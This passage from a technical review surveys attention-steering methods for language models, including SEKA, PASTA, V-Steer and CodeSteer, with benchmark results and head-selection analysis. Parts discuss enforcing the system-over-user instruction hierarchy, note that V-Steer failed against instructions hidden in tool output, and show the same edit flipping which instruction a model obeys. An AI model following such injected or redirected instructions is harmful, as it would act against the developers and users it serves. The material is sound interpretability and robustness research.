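| Gemma3-12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 68.5 | 97.7 | 47.3 | 55.6 |

For new facts in Qwen3-4B, random directions produced most of the improvement. A random projection lengthens the marked tokens' keys, which alone strengthens existing matches. The high score is therefore not good evidence that the learned directions represent relevance. The Gemma3-12B results are better evidence, because random directions helped much less with facts there and badly damaged the pronoun task.

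SEKA also worked on long prompts, where models often miss information in the middle. Li and colleagues put the answer to a question in one of 30 passages and boosted attention to roughly the 5th to the 25th. The models became much better at finding answers in the middle, sometimes better than near the ends. Steering a moderate number of heads, 41 or 48 of the 288 key-value heads in Qwen3-8B, improved accuracy in the middle with little loss elsewhere. Boosting all 30 passages did not remove the weakness in the middle and sometimes made it worse. PASTA generally reduced accuracy.

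On prompts averaging about 4,400 tokens, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds and nearly doubled memory use. A SEKA variant that mixes four sets of directions according to the final token's query added 0.27 seconds.

### Changing the values

A token's direct contribution to the score of a possible next word depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so a large weight does not guarantee much influence.

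Zeng and colleagues' method, V-Steer, therefore scales the values and leaves the attention weights unchanged. They designed it for conflicts between a user's message and a system message, which a developer writes and the model should obey first. For example, the system message might ask for an answer in English and the user for one in French. V-Steer works in four steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the word it is about to produce.
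2. For each head, add up the direct contributions that the system instruction's tokens make to this word's score, and do the same for the conflicting user instruction.
3. Select the heads in which the user instruction contributes more. Where several heads share values, one such head is enough to select the group.
4. In the selected heads, multiply the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25. Then generate the answer as usual.

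V-Steer is more closely related to attention steering than it may seem. For a single head and the same factors, the two methods give

attention steering: Σ_j m_j A_j v_j / Σ_k m_k A_k

value steering: Σ_j m_j A_j v_j

Steering the value and steering the attention weight give output vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. In the example with the sink, multiplying the instruction's value by 5 gives an output 1.8 times as long as multiplying its attention weight by 5, because value steering doesn't reduce the contributions of the sink and the other tokens.

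On Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer raised the share of answers that followed the system message from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent in one set of conflicts. In a similar set, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised the share from 6.6 to only 10.8 per cent, compared with 85.6 for V-Steer. Attention steering, using PASTA's reweighting but not its head search, reached 58 to 79 per cent depending on the setting and always scored lower than V-Steer. The researchers tuned the two methods separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of output length.

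V-Steer took 10.4 milliseconds per token, about the same as no steering, while attention steering took 24.7. A constant bias may avoid some of this extra time, since one could in principle store it as an extra coordinate of the key, matched by a 1 in every query.

#### The cost to ordinary answers

A simpler version of V-Steer boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, which removes the need to locate the conflicting instructions. At the default strength, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent, and scores on two other general tests fell by about two points each. Such drops are expected because the user message contains the question. Multiplying the user message's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 kept MMLU at 64.2 per cent, but the model then followed the system message in 60.6 per cent of conflicts, compared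 with 82.9 per cent at the default strength.

On a broader benchmark, the ordinary version also lowered scores when the two messages agreed, by 2.0 points on average but by 8.6 and 7.5 points on two safety tasks. When the messages conflicted, the average rose from 11.4 to 38.3, or to 47.6 with a reminder of the hierarchy in the prompt. Steering seems worthwhile when there is a serious conflict and harmful when there is none, so a practical system would first have to detect the conflict. Detection would not be enough for instructions hidden in a tool's output, where V-Steer alone scored zero.

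### Where the extra attention comes from

*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) measured how much of a steering effect in audio models depends on the sink. The study steered three models to describe what a chosen speaker had said in six-speaker recordings. Without steering, the models described the right speaker in 6 to 16 per cent of trials, less than the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. In 100 heads, the intervention added B to the scores of the chosen speaker's tokens and subtracted B from the scores of the other five speakers' tokens. The models then described the chosen speaker in 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of trials.

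For these results, B was 10,000, which makes a head attend to almost nothing else. In Ultravox, one of the models, a B of 5 gave 98.7 per cent, compared with 99.0 at 10,000. Das also measured where the chosen speaker's extra attention came from at three strengths. The table gives the shares in per cent.

| Bias B | From the other speakers | From the sink and the text of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
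| 2 | 82 | 18 |
| 5 | 17 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 93 |

At B = 5, the second column divides almost equally between the sink and the prompt. At B = 2, the bias mostly moves attention from the unwanted speakers to the wanted one, but Das notes that it does not do this at the strength that works.

A small calculation shows why the source of the added weight changes as B increases. Suppose a head gives 0.4 to the sink, 0.4 to the prompt, 0.03 to the chosen speaker and 0.17 to the other five together. With B = 2, the chosen speaker's weight rises to 0.21, and 81 per cent of the gain comes from the other speakers. With B = 5, it rises to 0.85, but the other speakers had only 0.17 to lose, so they can supply just 21 per cent of the gain. Any strong bias will produce this pattern in a head that initially paid little attention to the competing text.

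The bias also often drew attention away from the tokens the heads normally attend to. For each head, Das found the smallest group of tokens that received 80 per cent of the head's attention before steering. At B = 5, this group lost at least a tenth of that attention in 75.8 per cent of cases, compared with 54.7 per cent for random heads in the same layers.

Das proposes a control that changes only the sink's score, but did not run it. If this reproduced part of the effect, that part would come from turning up the heads' output. But making the same change to the sink's score in every trial cannot select one speaker over another, so it would not be enough unless the question identifies the speaker. A second control could hold the weights on the sink and the prompt at their original values and move attention only among the six speakers. If steering still worked, taking attention from the sink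 would not be necessary. If it failed, either the heads' output may need to be turned up or the speakers may have too little attention to redistribute.

### Choosing the heads

Das chose the 100 heads by asking about each speaker in turn and ranking the heads by how much of their attention to the recording went to that speaker. In Ultravox, the selected heads reached 99.0 per cent, while ten random sets of 100 other heads from the same layers reached between 0.7 and 66.3 per cent, with an average of 25. Because random sets can vary this much, a study that uses only one for comparison could make almost any selection method look good or bad. Zeng and colleagues give a single figure of 58.6 per cent for steering a random half of the heads, in the setting where the selected heads reached 83.5.

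Steering only the heads that V-Steer had not selected gave a result of 5.4 per cent, slightly worse than no steering. This result partly follows from the selection rule, so it is weaker evidence for the selection than it looks. The rule measures contributions to the word the model was about to produce, which in a failure is often the word the user wanted. In the heads it leaves out, the system message contributes about as much to that word as the user message does, or more. Boosting the system message in those heads can therefore push the model further towards the wrong answer.

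Steering all the heads gave 83.9 per cent, about the same as steering the selected ones. Zeng and colleagues prefer to steer only the selected heads because steering all of them made the output collapse into repetition 14 times as often, though still in only 0.29 per cent of outputs.

The ranking method can matter a great deal. For example, one head might give 0.10 of its attention to each of six speakers, while another gives 0.04 to the right speaker and 0.002 to each of the others. The first head gives the right speaker more attention, but only the second distinguishes that speaker from the rest. Ranking by amount of attention favours the first head, while Das's ranking favours the second. In Ultravox, the top 100 heads on the two rankings had only four in common, and the heads ranked by amount steered successfully in 1.7 per cent of trials. They were also in much earlier layers, so depth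 may explain some or all of the difference. Both rankings worked in the other two models, though ranking by amount was less effective.

CodeSteer selects heads by the amount of attention. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, used it to help models read obfuscated code, which does the same thing as the original but has meaningless names, useless statements or a rearranged structure. A program-analysis tool first finds the parts of the code that depend on the input and affect the output. It gives each token j a relevance p_j, and the method changes the attention weights to

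A_j′ = A_j (p_j + ε)^β / Σ_k A_k (p_k + ε)^β

where ε is a small constant and β sets the strength. This is again a bias on the score, equal to β log(p_j + ε). CodeSteer applies it in a band of late layers, to the quarter or so of heads in each layer that already attend most to the relevant code.

The models had to judge whether statements about a program's behaviour were true or false. For Qwen2.5-7B, obfuscation reduced first-attempt accuracy from 76.5 to 64.0 per cent on one set of Java programs, and steering raised it to 77.4. Across four models and two sets of programs, steering recovered between 28 and 107 per cent of the accuracy lost to obfuscation. Listing the relevant code in the prompt was less effective than steering in seven of the eight comparisons and about as effective in the other.

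CodeSteer did not help when the obfuscation rewrote an arithmetic expression or reversed a condition. This makes sense, because the difficulty in those cases is working out a single expression rather than finding the right line. In a sample of correctly answered problems, steering led to more step-by-step reasoning, but the share of explanations with an unsupported or invented step rose from 24.0 to 28.7 per cent.

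Rong and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen heads, so it's unclear whether it matters which quarter of the heads they steer. They also don't report steering the models on the original programs. Steered models were sometimes more accurate on obfuscated code than unsteered models were on the original, so the method may improve code reading in general rather than undo the effect of obfuscation.

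### Redirecting a model without explaining its heads

All these methods can change a model's behaviour without a correct description of any head. Most need only the positions of the marked tokens and a steering strength. The same edit can also serve opposite aims. When a prompt said that a chief executive wanted one thing and an intern another, Zeng and colleagues used V-Steer to favour the intern. The share of answers that followed the chief executive fell from 42.1 to 14.9 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that the researchers could control which instruction the model followed, but it doesn't explain why the heads had favoured the chief executive.

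Adding a bias to the attention score bypasses the QK circuit, so the result is the same whether or not the researcher's explanation of why the head attends where it does is correct. Scaling a named feature inside the queries or keys, as Kamath and colleagues did, tests that explanation. SEKA comes closer to such a test than a constant bias does because it uses directions in the keys, but its results with random directions show that steering can work without the right directions.

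Forcing attention can test claims about the OV circuit. If a head copies names, making it attend to a different name should raise the probability of that name. The attention sink's weight should stay the same, so that the head is redirected without also becoming more active. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns would prevent them from compensating. None of these studies tested a single head in this way. They steered many heads at once, often far beyond the usual range, so Das treats the audio results as evidence of what a model can be made to do through these heads, not necessarily of what it does by itself.

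One of Das's experiments tested a prediction about the heads by ranking those of a text-only model on a written version of the six-speaker task, then steering the heads in the same positions in the audio model. Ultravox and a second audio model were each built on the text model used for the ranking, while the third was only related to its text model. Steering picked out the target speaker in 80.8 to 95.0 per cent of trials, although the heads had been selected without any audio. These heads evidently help to pick out one passage among several in both text and sound.

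However, this describes the heads only as a group. In Ultravox, the best 50 of the 100 heads selected on audio reached 69.2 per cent and the best 25 reached 28.3 per cent, while random selections of about 70 from the same 100 did nearly as well as the full set. The heads overlap so much that the role of any one of them cannot be determined from this experiment.
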